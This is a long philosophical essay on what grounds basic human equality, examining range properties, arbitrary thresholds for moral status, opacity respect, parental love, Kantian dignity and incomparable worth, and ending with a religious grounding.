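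For differences above the line, Rawls relies on the claim that a greater moral capacity is just another natural asset. But he derives this claim from his principles of justice, which he derives from an agreement among parties he describes as equals. Someone who doubts that people are equal will not accept this description, so the principles cannot remove the doubt. Sagar (2017), in *Back to basics*, mentions this danger of assuming equality in the procedure that is supposed to justify it. Rawls acknowledges that "none of this is literally argument", and calls his account of equality the natural completion of his theory.

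The fact that nobody earns their natural abilities does not justify ignoring differences above the minimum, because nobody earns the minimum either. Rawls grants that whether someone has the capacity for a sense of justice is a contingency, and that it is still decisive. Floris also rejects the argument that differences above the threshold do not matter because they are contingencies.

Christiano (2014) defends a form of equality based on rationality, but ends with a dilemma about differences in rational capacity above a certain threshold. We could treat them like differences in natural talent, which call for some kind of redistribution but do not affect status. Or we could accept that they imply some differences in status, so that people are equal in one respect and unequal in another. Christiano does not claim to have fully justified his conclusion against the alternatives. If even a defender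 of equality considers both options available, the comparison with talent needs more support than Rawls gave it.

### Waldron's several capacities

Jeremy Waldron developed Rawls's idea at much greater length in *One Another's Equals*. He separates two claims that people often treat as one. "Continuous equality" means that humans do not differ from one another in basic worth in the way people commonly think humans differ from animals. "Distinctive equality" adds that humans are equal on a basis that actually sets them apart from animals. Waldron accepts both, so he has to solve McMahan's separation problem as well as the equality problem.

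Waldron does not think any single capacity can ground basic equality. According to Frajman's (2018) review of *One Another's Equals*, his list includes rationality, the moral capacity, free will and the ability to love. He treats each of these as a range property. VoegelinView's review of the book quotes him as expecting "a cluster of related capacities" that interact and develop over time. The reviewer thinks this reads like an evasion.

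Waldron's cluster of capacities has an advantage over reasoning alone as a basis for equality. Reasoning alone seems to leave out much of what people value in one another, such as the ability to love deeply, which a person who reasons poorly may still have. But the cluster complicates the threshold, because Waldron needs to say whether a person must reach the minimum in every capacity or whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. People also still vary under this view, since one person might have more of every capacity than another.

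Waldron uses the word "scintillation" for the way our attention moves back and forth between the range property that people share and the particular way each person has it. For example, a teacher marking one brilliant essay and one careless one notices how differently the students reason when she gives them different marks. She also sees both of them as people who can reason, so she explains the marks to each and listens if either objects. Waldron sees no conflict here, because when we respect people's shared capacities, we respect the abilities whose exercise will lead us to think better of some people than of others.

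This plausibly describes how equality and esteem coexist, and it helps with Steinhoff's lifeboat cases, in which people seem to value Schweitzer more than Hitler. It helps less against the variations objection. Sagar asks why we should focus on the range rather than the differences within it, if the underlying abilities make the range significant, and he complains that Waldron never answers. Scintillation cannot be the answer, because a sceptic's attention could move back and forth in the same way. The sceptic would notice that both students can reason and that one reasons far better, and conclude that both facts affect their worth.

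As Amia Srinivasan explains in The New York Review of Books, Waldron offers no proof of equality and expects his account to persuade only people who are already committed to it. A sexist, for instance, will see the differences between men and women as reasons to exclude women, while an egalitarian will see mere differences. Waldron hopes to strengthen his readers' existing commitment by showing how equality fits the facts about human beings. But those readers may still want to know whether their commitment is justified, and Waldron leaves that question unanswered.

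The reviewers disagree about whether religion fills the gap. Sagar thinks that Waldron's belief in equality rests on his Anglican faith, in which the same story of creation, sin, penitence and redemption applies to every human life. Frajman thinks that Waldron does not seem inclined to rely on scripture or revelation, but that the book depends on a Judeo-Christian worldview more than Waldron realises. If everyone has a part in such a story, being within the range matters in a way that the degrees do not, because clever and simple sinners alike need forgiveness. Readers who do not believe the story will need another reason to think that the range matters in this way.

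Waldron's threshold also seems to exclude some profoundly disabled people, who lack capacities within the "ordinary range" he looks for. He responds that their bodies develop in ways that make sense only for a creature meant to reason and love, much as the tongue and larynx of a child who will never speak are still organs for speech. Srinivasan doubts that biological function has this ethical weight. If it did, she asks, would a deaf person be "meant" to hear, or a happily childless woman "meant" to have children?

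### Whether a vague line is still arbitrary

Arneson's complaint about where the line is drawn applies to nearly every theory of moral status. Giacomo Floris and Dick Timmer examine it most thoroughly in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, published online in November 2025. They argue that wherever we draw the line, nobody can explain why beings just above it have a status that beings just below it lack.

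The usual reply is that the line is only vague. Allen Buchanan, for example, bases moral status on the ability to give and respond to reasons. He admits that the lower boundary of this ability may be fuzzy, but points out that many individuals clearly have it. Many vague boundaries are harmless. Nobody can say exactly how many centimetres make a person tall, but we still know that a professional basketball player is tall.

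Floris and Timmer think this reply confuses arbitrariness with vagueness. A threshold is arbitrary if we have no sufficient reason for putting it at one level rather than another. It is vague if, at some degrees of the relevant capacity, it is indeterminate whether a being has the status even when we know all the facts about that being. If an animal falls in a vague area, we can cautiously treat it as though it had the status, but caution is not enough if the line itself is arbitrary, and we have to change the theory.

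They then argue that a vague threshold is arbitrary too. Suppose status is indeterminate between 25 and 35. A being at 25 would get the benefit of the doubt while a being at 24 would not, and nobody could say why the grey area starts there. They say the grey area has to start somewhere, because otherwise it would spread over the whole scale.

This last step is too quick. It is also unclear exactly where the borderline cases of "tall" begin, yet a man of 150 centimetres is clearly not tall. A believer in thresholds could say the same about moral status. Floris and Timmer's argument about the stakes is better. It is acceptable to tell a child to come home when it gets dark, since little depends on the exact minute. Much more depends on whether a being has full moral status, because this may decide whether others are allowed to kill it for their own benefit. Even if the boundary has no sharp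 edges, the theory attaches an enormous moral difference to a short stretch of the scale.

Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, similarly objects to theories that link an insignificant empirical difference to a momentous difference in moral status. He does not think an intermediate status like McMahan's solves the problem. He concludes that if we want to keep equality, we must base it on a binary property that does not depend on a threshold. He tentatively suggests phenomenal consciousness, which a being has if there is something it is like to be that being.

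Zuolo replies that this only moves the threshold. Consciousness presumably depends on features of the nervous system that come in degrees, so some level of them, or some combination of levels, would have to be enough for consciousness. Floris and Timmer make a similar argument about other properties that look binary. Defenders of such properties sometimes compare them to water, which can be cold or very cold but is either frozen or not. Floris and Timmer answer that the laws of nature explain why water freezes at a particular temperature, while nothing comparable explains why a particular level of reasoning makes a being a person.

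The comparison with water may work better for consciousness than for personhood. If consciousness begins abruptly at some point, neuroscience might one day explain why it begins there. Floris and Timmer allow that such a sudden change is more plausible for something as basic as consciousness than for autonomy or rational agency, the capacities most defenders of human equality rely on.

Another way to avoid choosing a level is to say that any amount of the capacity is enough. Shelly Kagan takes this approach to autonomy, on the grounds that others have something to respect only if a being can make choices at all. This answers the arbitrariness objection fairly well, though Floris and Timmer doubt that anyone can say exactly which abilities amount to a minimal degree of autonomy. But it does not lead to equality. Kagan thinks that rights grow stronger as autonomy increases, which makes people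 unequal. If rights did not grow stronger, even the slightest autonomy would confer full status. Arneson imagines a creature that sets itself only three goals in its life, one each decade, and each time the goal is to have lunch now; few people would regard this creature as their equal.

### Replacing the cliff with a slope

Floris and Timmer conclude that theories of moral status need thresholds and that these thresholds will always be arbitrary. To make less depend on them, they propose the moderate discontinuity view, on which a being just above a threshold has only moderately higher status than a being just below it. Any large difference in status between two beings on opposite sides must come mainly from how far they are from the threshold.

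The table below shows the effect using the invented scores from earlier. Its figures measure how much a being's interests count, with 1 as full status. Under the sharp line, beings below 30 have a hundredth of full status per point, and everyone else has full status. Under the sloped versions, status rises steadily until it reaches 1, at a score of either 30 or 50, and then stays level.

| Being | Score | Sharp line at 30 | Slope up to 30 | Slope up to 50 |
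|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 15 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Just below 30 | 29 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Just above 30 | 31 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| First human | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Second human | 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third human | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two points between 29 and 31 more than triple a being's status with the sharp line, but add only about 3 per cent with a slope up to 30. With the slope, a mistake about the exact position of the line therefore does much less harm to beings close to it. The position still matters, because if status levels off at 50 instead of 30, the first human is no longer equal to the other two. Anyone who uses the slope to defend human equality must therefore explain why it ends below every person's score.

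The slope also raises the status of some animals, which creates the conflict mentioned earlier between the equality of persons and their superiority over animals. Floris and Timmer ask us to imagine a dolphin just below the line and a three-year-old child just above it. The child's interests can count only a little more than the dolphin's, and if adults have the same status as the child, the same is true of their interests. To rank adults far above dolphins, we would have to rank them well above three-year-olds. Floris and Timmer keep equality, so they infer that minor medical improvements or entertainment cannot justify harming dolphins or apes.

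The argument depends on where real animals fall on the scale. Persons could still be greatly superior to mice, which are far below the line, and to all animals if none came close to it. A defender of human superiority could also reject the premise that an arbitrary line cannot mark a large moral difference, but would then have to accept that the child's interests count far more than the dolphin's because of a line that could just as reasonably have been drawn with both on the same side.

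Replacing a sharp threshold with a gradual slope does not explain why status should stop rising. Floris and Timmer describe one version in which status keeps rising above the line, and their case against sharp thresholds does not rule it out. If the slope ends at 30, each point up to 30 adds a thirtieth of full status, and the next 60 points add nothing. Someone who believes in equality still has to explain what changes at 30.

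## Why differences above the threshold might not matter

Perhaps a score of 30 changes how others ought to respond to a person, even though nothing special happens to her capacities at that point. If the right response to people above 30 takes no account of how capable they are, someone who scores 40 and someone who scores 90 could have the same status. Ian Carter (2011) developed the most influential version of this idea in *Respect and the Basis of Equality*. His version depends on what it means to respect someone.

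### Declining to look inside

Carter came to the problem through a debate about what a just society should distribute equally. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people naturally differ in what they can do with the same resources, and he wanted to make their basic capabilities equal. In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview about his work, Carter (2021) recalls wondering what could justify equalizing capabilities if people were not already equal in some other way. Aristotle also thought that people's abilities were naturally unequal, but he did not propose to equalize them.

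Carter agrees with Rawls that people are equal in reaching the minimum for moral personality, but he thinks we need a separate reason to consider only whether they reach it. That reason cannot be that people are equals, because the argument would then be circular. He finds it in what he calls "opacity respect", which means taking people's abilities as agents for granted, without looking behind their choices to grade the capacities involved.

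Suppose a woman applies for a licence to open a café. An official may check that she is an adult and that her kitchen is clean. He must not investigate how well she reasons about her life and give her a weaker right to choose her own work if she reasons badly. Even if he already knows that she reasons badly, he should ignore it when he makes his decision.

Carter thinks people need not keep this distance in every setting, and that it suits the relation between a state and its citizens better than intimate relationships. The philosopher Christopher Nathan objected that the theory would still rule out many ordinary judgements about other people's abilities. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, Carter (2019) replies by distinguishing two versions of the theory. On the "state only" account, only the state has to treat people as opaque. On the "twofold" account, private individuals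 must do so too, but only for the basic capacities that make someone an agent, while the state must also ignore some less basic ones. An employer could still hire the better accountant, since skill with accounts is presumably not a basic capacity.

The state-only account is easier to accept, but it cannot support basic equality by itself. It might explain why a court should punish the murder of a dull man as severely as the murder of a brilliant one, but not why the two murders are equally wrong. A murderer is usually a private person, so the state's duties to the victim are not his.

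### Whether opacity only hides inequality

Christiano (2014), in *Rationality, Equal Status and Egalitarianism*, objects that a duty not to look at people's relative status does not make their status equal. The duty shows at most that we should act as if their status were equal.

In *Basic Equality Revisited*, a reply to several critics, Carter (2021) holds that societies construct people's moral or political status, and that they ought to make it depend directly on the range property, not on the varying capacities underneath. Voting works in much the same way. Once the law gives the vote to everyone over 18, a 19-year-old and a 60-year-old are equally voters, and no hidden fact makes one more of a voter than the other. If moral status is similar, opacity respect does not conceal an unequal status, because the only status people have is the one that others give them.

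This reply suits political status better than moral status. Most people think it would be wrong to kill a stranger even if no society had ever given him any standing. Carter could say that others owed the stranger respect all along and that societies ought to recognise this. But then the stranger's moral status rests on the duty of respect rather than on any standing a society gives him, and a sceptic will ask whether people owe everyone the same degree of respect. If agency is the reason for the duty, perhaps those with more agency have a stronger claim to respect.

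Carter's theory makes a good answer possible, because finding out who has the stronger claim would require the same assessment that even a weak claim forbids. This gives us a reason to stop at the minimum, a reason that Rawls's threshold lacked. The answer is less convincing when people know about the differences without investigating. Everyone in a village may already know that one neighbour is an excellent judge of moral questions and that another can barely follow them. Carter would tell the villagers to disregard this knowledge, but the sceptic asked why they should.

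### Whether respect already assumes equality

Christiano also suspects that the argument begs the question. Carter lets us inspect people's capacities to see whether they reach the minimum, and then tells us to stop. But if a higher status began at some higher level, we would have a reason to check whether anyone had reached it. Christiano thinks that such a status is at least conceivable, because people have traditionally ranked God and the angels above humans for their far greater reason. And anyone who could show that no higher status is possible would already have defended equality without using opacity respect.

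A defender could allow a very coarse inspection. With thresholds at 30 and 500, a test might show only which of three bands a being falls into, and every human above 30 would get the same result. This would keep those humans equal without ruling out higher beings in advance. But the defender would also need a reason not to add another threshold at 60, and opacity respect does not provide one.

The appeal to disrespect may itself be circular. If grading people is disrespectful only because it ranks them, a sceptic who thinks people differ in rank has no reason to accept the duty not to grade them. Carter mentions the "tolerant racist", who has a low opinion of other people's basic abilities but chooses not to interfere with them. Carter considers this tolerance disrespectful, and most readers will agree, but they may simply be offended by the belief that some people are inferior.

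An example without any ranking would be better evidence. Suppose a government made every adult attend an interview to prove that she could run her own life, and everybody passed with the same score. Many people would still resent the interview and complain that the government had no business examining them. So it can be wrong to assess people's capacities even when nobody ranks lower than anybody else, which supports Carter's claim that the duty does not rest on equality.

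### People who need help

People resent an examination much less when it helps them. A government that wants to compensate citizens for weak powers of planning or judgement has to find out whose powers are weak. Carter accepts that it must not do this if these powers are among the capacities that make someone a moral person. It may still equalise external things such as income and liberties, because it can do so without assessing anybody's mind. Gabriel Wollner, another political philosopher, concludes "so much the worse for opacity respect" (quoted by Floris), because he thinks the duty to help is more important.

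Carter replies that he has not yet seen a convincing alternative account of what makes people equal. Wollner proposes that people are equal because they are human, but Carter thinks this either favours one species arbitrarily or includes too many beings. The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. A man who cannot manage his money might ask for an assessment to get a support worker, and an assessment he asked for seems much less disrespectful than one the state imposes. It would still be wrong to treat the result as lowering his status, which suggests that how people use an assessment matters more than whether they make one.

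Children are a harder case because they have a right to protection and education, as Floris points out, and nobody can educate a child without paying attention to what she understands. Carter himself does not think opacity respect is appropriate towards beings who are not yet moral agents, so if children are one another's equals, something other than opacity respect must explain why.

### Luck, talent and changes of kind

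Floris looks for a more general explanation and first rejects what he calls the contingency argument. Nobody who believes in equality thinks that race or gender affects a person's worth. The argument is that an unusually great capacity for reason is another accident of birth, so it should not affect worth either. As with Rawls's natural assets, the reply is that reaching the minimum is an accident of birth too.

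Someone might answer that reaching the minimum is less of an accident than how far a person exceeds it. We can easily imagine a woman being slightly more or less rational than she is, but it is harder to imagine that she never became a person. Floris responds that if this difference is one of degree, personhood will count for more than extra capacity, but extra capacity will still count for something. Floris also responds that people vary in how easily they might have failed to become persons. Of two infants who grow up to be rational adults, one may have started life with a severe cognitive disability. It was more of an accident that she became a person, so by this reasoning her personhood would matter less than the other's.

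Christiano gives a different reason for treating extra capacity as a talent. He imagines two people who love the same Beethoven quartet and have had the same musical education. One hears far more in it, purely because he has a greater rational capacity. If a drug could improve the other's listening, it might seem unfair not to give it to him. But if capacity determined status, the drug would raise his status, and Christiano thinks we have no reason to raise it, because status is something we respond to rather than promote. He infers that we already think of such differences as differences in talent.

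A sceptic can accept the example but reject the inference. We might give the man the drug so that he can enjoy the music more, and the rise in his status might be a side effect. Christiano also notices that, on his own view, fairness would seem to favour transferring capacity from the better listener to the worse one if that were possible. He resists this partly because it would use the better listener as a mere means, but also because her greater capacities seem to deserve a certain respect, which is close to the sceptic's own view.

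Christiano still has to explain why differences in capacity are like differences in talent only above the threshold. He suggests that crossing the threshold changes what kind of being something is. Giving a chimpanzee human powers of reason would replace it with a new kind of being, so nobody could owe this to the chimpanzee. A human who became more rational would remain the same kind of being, and the same principles would still apply to her.

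Floris doubts that all changes above the threshold preserve identity. He describes Sara, who has a subtle moral understanding and a complex plan for her life, and asks whether she would still be Sara if she could grasp only a few principles and make only simple choices. Christiano could say that Sara would still be a person, even if she were no longer quite the same one. Babies are a bigger problem for him, because they start below the threshold and cross it as they grow up, yet nobody thinks a child replaces the baby she once was. Christiano could reply that a baby already belongs to the rational kind, but then belonging to the kind does not require having the capacities. Christiano concedes that his argument involves a difficult metaphysics of essences.

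Christiano also points out that some duties do not involve comparing people. When we see that someone can run her own life by values she understands, it is fitting not to use her merely for other people's purposes. We may not use a slightly less rational person this way even occasionally, so the duty has the same content for everyone above the threshold, though its strength might differ. Christiano allows that if one of two people has to be pushed out of a lifeboat, it might be less bad to push the less capable one. He leans towards the comparison with talent, and he returns to the subject in *Equal moral status and the collective nature of rationality* (2024).

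### A fitting way to value people

Floris thinks that Carter's theory has the right structure even if opacity respect turns out to be the wrong attitude. Whatever gives people their status is valuable, and valuable things call for particular responses. If the right response to persons ignores how far above the minimum they are, then differences above the minimum do not affect their status. Floris sets three conditions for an attitude that could play this role:

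- It must be fitting, as praise is a fitting response to someone who has done something commendable and blame is not.
- It must be basic to what people owe one another, so that other duties do not easily override it.
- It must be independent, which means that the reason for adopting it cannot already include a belief in equality.

If the attitude also ignored every other quality that people have in unequal amounts, it would meet Husi's condition about such qualities.

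Floris describes the form that a successful defence of the threshold must take, which he calls the only viable option, but he does not say which attitude adults owe one another. Independence is the hardest condition to meet. According to Floris, Darwall's recognition respect fails it because Darwall argues that such respect has no degrees on the grounds that people are equals. A sceptic could agree that everybody deserves respect and still think that the right kind of respect varies with how capable they are. So the account needs at least one convincing example of an attitude that does not vary with people's degree of capacity, for some reason other than that they are equals.

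### The example of parental love

Floris and Spotorno (2023), in *Parental Love and Filial Equality*, find such an example in the family. They ask why parents should treat their own children as equals, which is a separate question from why all children have equal moral status. In one of their cases, a father called Bob has three children who want to learn an instrument. He hires the best piano teacher in the area for David, stops Claire's violin lessons when money is short, and forbids Eveline to learn the trumpet. Eveline lacks an entitlement that David has, while Claire has it too but Bob gives hers less weight.

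The usual accounts of what parents owe their children do not explain what Bob does wrong. If the duties came from a biological tie, he would owe less to an adopted child. If they came from a close relationship, he could favour the child whose interests he shared, because closeness comes in degrees. Floris and Spotorno argue that love gives a better explanation. A loving parent tries to see each child as she is, so love is attentive in a way that opacity respect is not. But the parent does not decide how much to love his children by measuring them against a standard of perfection. Floris and Spotorno call this "normative blindness". A mother can know that one daughter is quicker than the other without this affecting how much each of them counts.

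They add that one daughter's quickness was never a reason to give her a higher status, so their mother's love does not work by holding such a reason back. If it did, someone could say that the daughters were still unequal and that love only stopped their mother from acting on the inequality. Christiano makes the same point about opacity respect.

The argument also requires that parents have a duty to love their children. Otherwise it would show only that parents who love their children should treat them as equals. Nobody can feel affection on demand, but Floris and Spotorno distinguish that feeling from the attitude of valuing a child for her own sake and paying attention to her needs. They think parents have a duty to hold this attitude, which they can do even if they feel no affection.

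The account describes good parents well, but it is less clear that love makes them treat their children equally. Floris and Spotorno cite research showing that American parents tend to prefer sons to daughters and to invest more in abler children. Many of these parents presumably love all their children. If we say they do not love their children in the right way, we may be relying on a prior belief that children are equals, and then love would fail the test of independence.

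Suppose a father cared a little less about his only daughter after every bad school report. He would be failing her as a parent, even though she had no siblings for him to prefer. We can therefore see, without first assuming that children are equals, that a parent's love should not depend on a child's ability. This supports normative blindness more strongly than any comparison between siblings could.

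However, this example is hard to extend from families to everyone else. Floris and Spotorno think that parents love children who have certain valuable properties to a sufficient degree, but many parents love a child with a profound cognitive disability just as much, so perhaps love requires no minimum capacity. If so, it is a poor model for a threshold. Floris and Spotorno themselves say that love is the wrong attitude to expect from strangers. Parental love shows that there can be a good reason to ignore differences in ability, but not that all adults owe one another a similar attitude.

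### When someone can measure capacities accurately

Suppose an instrument could measure rational capacity without error and gave two adults scores of 40 and 90. Such an instrument would weaken the practical argument for treating them alike, which depends on the fact that people misjudge one another.

Carter's argument would still apply. An accurate reading is at least as intrusive as a mistaken one, so the state should not use the instrument on its citizens. If somebody published the scores, the state should not act on them, even to help the person who scored 40, unless perhaps she had asked for help.

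Christiano would be more willing to use the scores. If extra capacity is like a talent, lower scores could help identify people who may have a claim to treatment that would raise their capacity. But he doubts that a society could rank its members by rationality in a way they would all accept, because they disagree about what is good, and any standard of rationality would have to favor some of their views over others. A perfect instrument would not end that disagreement, since somebody would first have to decide what it should measure.

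On Floris and Spotorno's account, a mother who received her children's scores could use them to decide which child needed a tutor, but not whose pain mattered more or which child to pull out of a river first. If adults owe one another an attitude that resembles love in this respect, strangers could use the two adults' scores in the same way, to find out what help each needs. Someone who doubted that there was any such attitude could read the same scores as a ranking, and the accuracy of the instrument would not prove either reading wrong.

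## All-or-nothing properties and worth that cannot be compared

The scores of 40 and 90 would not threaten equality if worth depended on a property that people either have fully or lack. Nobody would then need a special attitude, such as opacity respect, to explain why differences above a minimum do not count. Arneson says that finding such a property would dissolve the equality problem. Rawls's and Waldron's range properties are also binary, but each covers a stretch of some scale, and a sceptic can always ask about differences along that stretch. The property sought here must have no scale behind it and must be important enough to give people their worth. The best-known secular candidates have trouble meeting both requirements.

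### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons differ from other creatures in having "second-order volitions". A smoker has a first-order desire for a cigarette. If she wishes she did not want it, she has a second-order desire, a desire about a desire. If she also wants her desire to stay healthy to determine what she does, she has a second-order volition. Frankfurt calls an agent without such volitions a "wanton", because it does not care which of its desires moves it to act.

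A creature either has some second-order volitions or has none, and Arneson sees no obvious underlying quantity that varies from person to person. He objects that the difference between having some and having none can be trivial. He imagines two kinds of deer that differ in only one way. When deer of the first kind are in heat, they feel a passing revulsion against their usual desire to graze, and will that desire to stop. The feeling neither comes from reflection nor leads to any. These "Frankfurt deer" have second-order volitions, but it would be odd to count them, and not the other deer, as persons.

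Arneson also imagines intelligent beings on a distant planet who work out what is good and almost always do it. Because their feelings agree with their judgements, they never form desires about their desires, yet they seem to be persons. One could object that nobody can reason about how to act without some higher-order reflection, so these beings must have second-order volitions. But that would only make such volitions necessary for being a person, and the deer example would still show that they are not sufficient.

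A defender of Frankfurt could count only the volitions that come from careful reflection. This would exclude the deer, but some people reflect more carefully than others, so the variation returns. It may also return because Frankfurt requires persons to have these volitions, not just the capacity for them. If using a capacity gives a being a higher status than leaving it unused, perhaps using it more gives a higher status still. But an unused capacity may not be enough for equal status. Arneson describes a mouse whose brain contains human powers of reason that it will never use, because it has an unshakeable disposition to live as a mouse. He is not sure that these powers would make the mouse our equal.

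### Choosing ends and trying to do right

Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), bases human dignity on autonomy. As Arneson explains it, autonomy includes the capacities to set goals, or "ends", for oneself and to regulate one's choices by what morality requires. In a passage Arneson quotes, Kant recalls despising "the know-nothing rabble" until Rousseau set him straight.

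A Kantian can argue that these capacities have no degrees. Someone who can set only simple ends is still able to set ends. People who reason well will set better ends, but the Kantian can attribute this to differences in other abilities, such as skill at mathematics, that affect how well they use the same basic capacity. Similarly, two citizens have one vote each even if one votes far more wisely.

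Arneson used the creature that chose lunch three times in three decades to answer this argument. It can set ends, so if this capacity has no degrees, the creature has it as fully as anybody. But people seem to value the ability to set sensible ends at a reasonable pace, after weighing many considerations, and this ability varies. There might also be several all-or-nothing capacities that matter to status, in which case someone who had them all would outrank someone who lacked one. Arneson thinks believers in equality could perhaps manage that problem.

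The moral half of autonomy faces similar objections. Kant seems to have thought that ordinary intelligence is enough to tell right from wrong, but some moral problems are very hard, and Arneson sees no upper limit to the reasoning they may require. A Kantian might reply that dignity lies in doing what one believes to be right, even if one is mistaken. Yet when somebody's conscience is always wrong, a weak will is more likely to lead to the right act than a strong one. Conscientiousness also varies, since genes and upbringing make it easier for some people to resist temptation.

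The Kantian could still say that everyone can at least try to do right. Arneson expects people to differ in this ability too, which is plausible if trying means a serious and sustained effort. If the faintest effort counts, perhaps everyone is equally able to try, but then the capacity is as slight as the lunch-eater's capacity to set ends.

### A property that is both simple and important

Frankfurt's and Kant's proposals face the same dilemma. If a property is simple enough to be all-or-nothing, a creature that nobody regards as an equal may have it, but if we add whatever would make the property impressive, it comes in degrees. However, two examples do not prove that every candidate will fail, and a property could in principle be both simple and important.

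Having a point of view is a good candidate for an all-or-nothing basis for equality. If there is nothing it is like to be something, nothing can matter to it, so whether it has a point of view is not a trivial difference. The philosopher George Sher bases equality on a form of subjectivity organised around assumptions such as that one continues to exist over time, that there is an external world and that there are reasons to act. He thinks a being either has this subjectivity or does not.

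Lipshitz (2018), in *A Defense of Basic Equality*, replies that "having" something need not be all-or-nothing. A person either has a car or does not, but can have more or less money. The unity of a mind does not rule out degrees either, because one undivided pain can be greater than another. People also differ in how well they understand Sher's assumptions and how firmly they believe them.

Bare consciousness requires no particular beliefs, so the point about assumptions does not apply to it. But many animals are almost certainly conscious, so anyone who based equality on consciousness alone would have to give up the belief that humans have a higher status than mice. Sher's assumptions might exclude mice, but they are also the part of his account that people grasp to different degrees. So consciousness may solve the equality problem only for someone willing to leave the separation problem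 unsolved.

### Whether the ground must be able to vary

Some sceptics object to all binary properties. They demand a property that could vary among humans but in fact does not. Two people who are both 180 centimetres tall are equal in height, but their heights could have differed. People who have a binary property cannot have different amounts of it, so the sceptics doubt that they can have it equally. Lipshitz was undecided about this objection in 2018, but in 2024 examined several ways of supporting the demand and concluded that they all fail.

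Suppose a woman's will divides her money equally among her children. None of them can be more her child than the others, so the property that entitles them to a share has no degrees. The shares could have differed, but they are equal because being her child is the only thing that counts. Similarly, a believer in equality needs to show that people have the same status, and a property without degrees could explain why they do. The variations objection would not apply to such a property, because people could not have it to different degrees.

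It is harder to show that the binary property is the one that matters. We can describe anything that comes in degrees in all-or-nothing terms. Lipshitz imagines a spokesman for the richest one per cent who tells protesters that there is no inequality, because rich and poor alike have money. Both groups do have money, but the protesters care about how much. Believers in equality therefore need a reason to think that differences in degree are irrelevant to worth, just as they did when they relied on a threshold. Husi's condition about other qualities also applies to binary properties.

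A binary property also does not solve the problem of scope. Lipshitz points out that animals seem to have some moral status, even if it is lower than ours, so a property that humans have and animals lack cannot be the only source of status. A defender could reply that the property gives a higher status and the ability to suffer a lower one. But humans who lack the property, perhaps because of a severe cognitive impairment, would then have only the lower status.

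### Price and dignity

Kant also suggests that human worth is of a special kind. He says that everything has either a price or a dignity. An equivalent can replace a thing that has a price, but nothing can replace a thing that has dignity. Skill and hard work have a price, because an employer can find someone else who works equally well. A child has dignity, so parents who have a second child after the first one dies have not replaced the first.

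The argument that people are equal because they have no price, and so cannot be ranked, confuses three different claims, which the table separates.

| Claim about two people | Could one be worth more than the other? | Are they worth the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Each has infinite worth | Yes, if some infinities are larger than others | Not necessarily |
| Their worth is incomparable | No | No |
| Their worth is equal | No | Yes |

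Lipshitz explains the appeal of infinite worth with an example in which Jane has a few good qualities that Joe lacks. If each of them already has infinite worth, Jane's extra qualities add nothing. Similarly, adding five members to an infinite set does not make it larger. But some infinite sets are larger than others. The set of real numbers, for instance, is larger than the set of whole numbers. So infinite worth makes people equal only if everyone's worth is infinite to the same degree.

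Even then, infinite worth would be hard to accept. Combining two infinite sets of the same size produces a set no larger than either, so by the same reasoning two people would be worth no more together than one alone, and it would be unclear why a lifeguard should save both when she can. Lipshitz considers infinite worth hyperbolic because people and their good qualities are finite. He knows of only one secular defence in analytic philosophy, a ten-page paper in which Robert Hartman offers four proofs. Most defenders of infinite worth are religious, and Lipshitz grants that the claim makes more sense if a God of infinite value can confer such value on people.

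Incomparable worth is closer to Kant's idea that a person has no equivalent. Suppose Ann scores 80 for reasoning and 40 for kindness, while Ben scores 40 for reasoning and 80 for kindness. If nothing determines how much reasoning a given amount of kindness is worth, neither person ranks above the other, but they are not equal either. If they were equal, raising Ann's reasoning score to 85 would put her ahead of Ben. It does not, because there is still no way to weigh her reasoning against his kindness.

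As Lipshitz points out, equality is itself a comparison, so people cannot be equal in worth if their worth is incomparable. Incomparability does rule out one person being worth more than another, and it might even keep humans from ranking below a far superior mind. But suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it. If their worth is incomparable, she cannot justify her choice by saying that one patient is worth more, but it does not follow that their claims to the drug are equally strong or that she ought to give them equal chances.

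The philosopher Geoffrey Cupit tries to explain why people of incomparable worth should receive equal treatment. We often have good reasons to treat people unequally because of their differences, as when an orchestra hires the better violinist. But if we always did this, we would imply that such comparisons capture everything about a person. When we treat people equally in other matters, despite knowing they differ, we express the belief that their worth goes beyond what we can compare.

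Lipshitz replies by imagining a world in which people are equal in every quality that matters. If its inhabitants treated one another equally, they might suggest that they had compared themselves and found no difference. By Cupit's reasoning, they would have to treat one another unequally in some way to show that their worth was incomparable. This seems absurd and suggests that Cupit has explained what equal treatment can express, but not why people have a right to it.

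### Dignity as a status

In *The dignity of humanity*, Bader argues that for Kant dignity is not a kind of value at all. Even if dignity had infinite or incomparable value, this would at most rule out trading a person for mere things. It would not rule out trading one person for several, because one person's dignity would still be comparable with another's. If dignity were a value to promote, someone could argue for using one person merely as a means to stop five others from being used that way, which is not what Kant had in mind.

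Bader also points out that Kant calls only the good will unconditionally good. All rational beings have what Kant calls "humanity", but not all have a good will, so humanity cannot be unconditionally good. This matters for equality because some people plainly have a better will than others. If dignity belonged only to the good will, the wicked would not have it. On Bader's reading, dignity is a status that others must respect in anyone who has humanity, whether or not that person is good.

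Kant tells us to act only on principles that we could will to be laws for everyone. To have dignity is to belong to the group that "everyone" refers to. Dignity therefore has no degrees, because a universal law covers each member of the group in the same way, however well that member reasons.

But a universal law can still favour some people over others. For example, a rule could require everyone, including the less capable, to rescue the more capable person first. Lipshitz reports that Kai Nielsen similarly argued that moral principles can be universal and still rank types of people, as long as they do not single out particular individuals. A Kantian could answer that no rational person would accept the rescue rule as a law for all. But to establish equality, the Kantian would have to show this without assuming that people are equals.

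### Equal before God

Religious believers can explain equality by people's relation to God, who made them all in his image or loves them all. Louis Pojman (1991), in *A Critique of Contemporary Egalitarianism*, argues that equal human rights belong naturally in a Christian worldview. He begins with the variations objection and finds no natural ability that everyone has to the same degree. He compares secular believers in equality to children who pick flowers and try to plant them without roots.

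Pojman concedes that belief in God is not enough to establish equal worth, since God could have created people unequal. He therefore sets out two further arguments from Jewish and Christian tradition. One, the "Essentialist Argument", holds that God gave every human the same amount of whatever property constitutes worth. This would satisfy even sceptics who demand a property that could vary but does not, because God could have given people different amounts.

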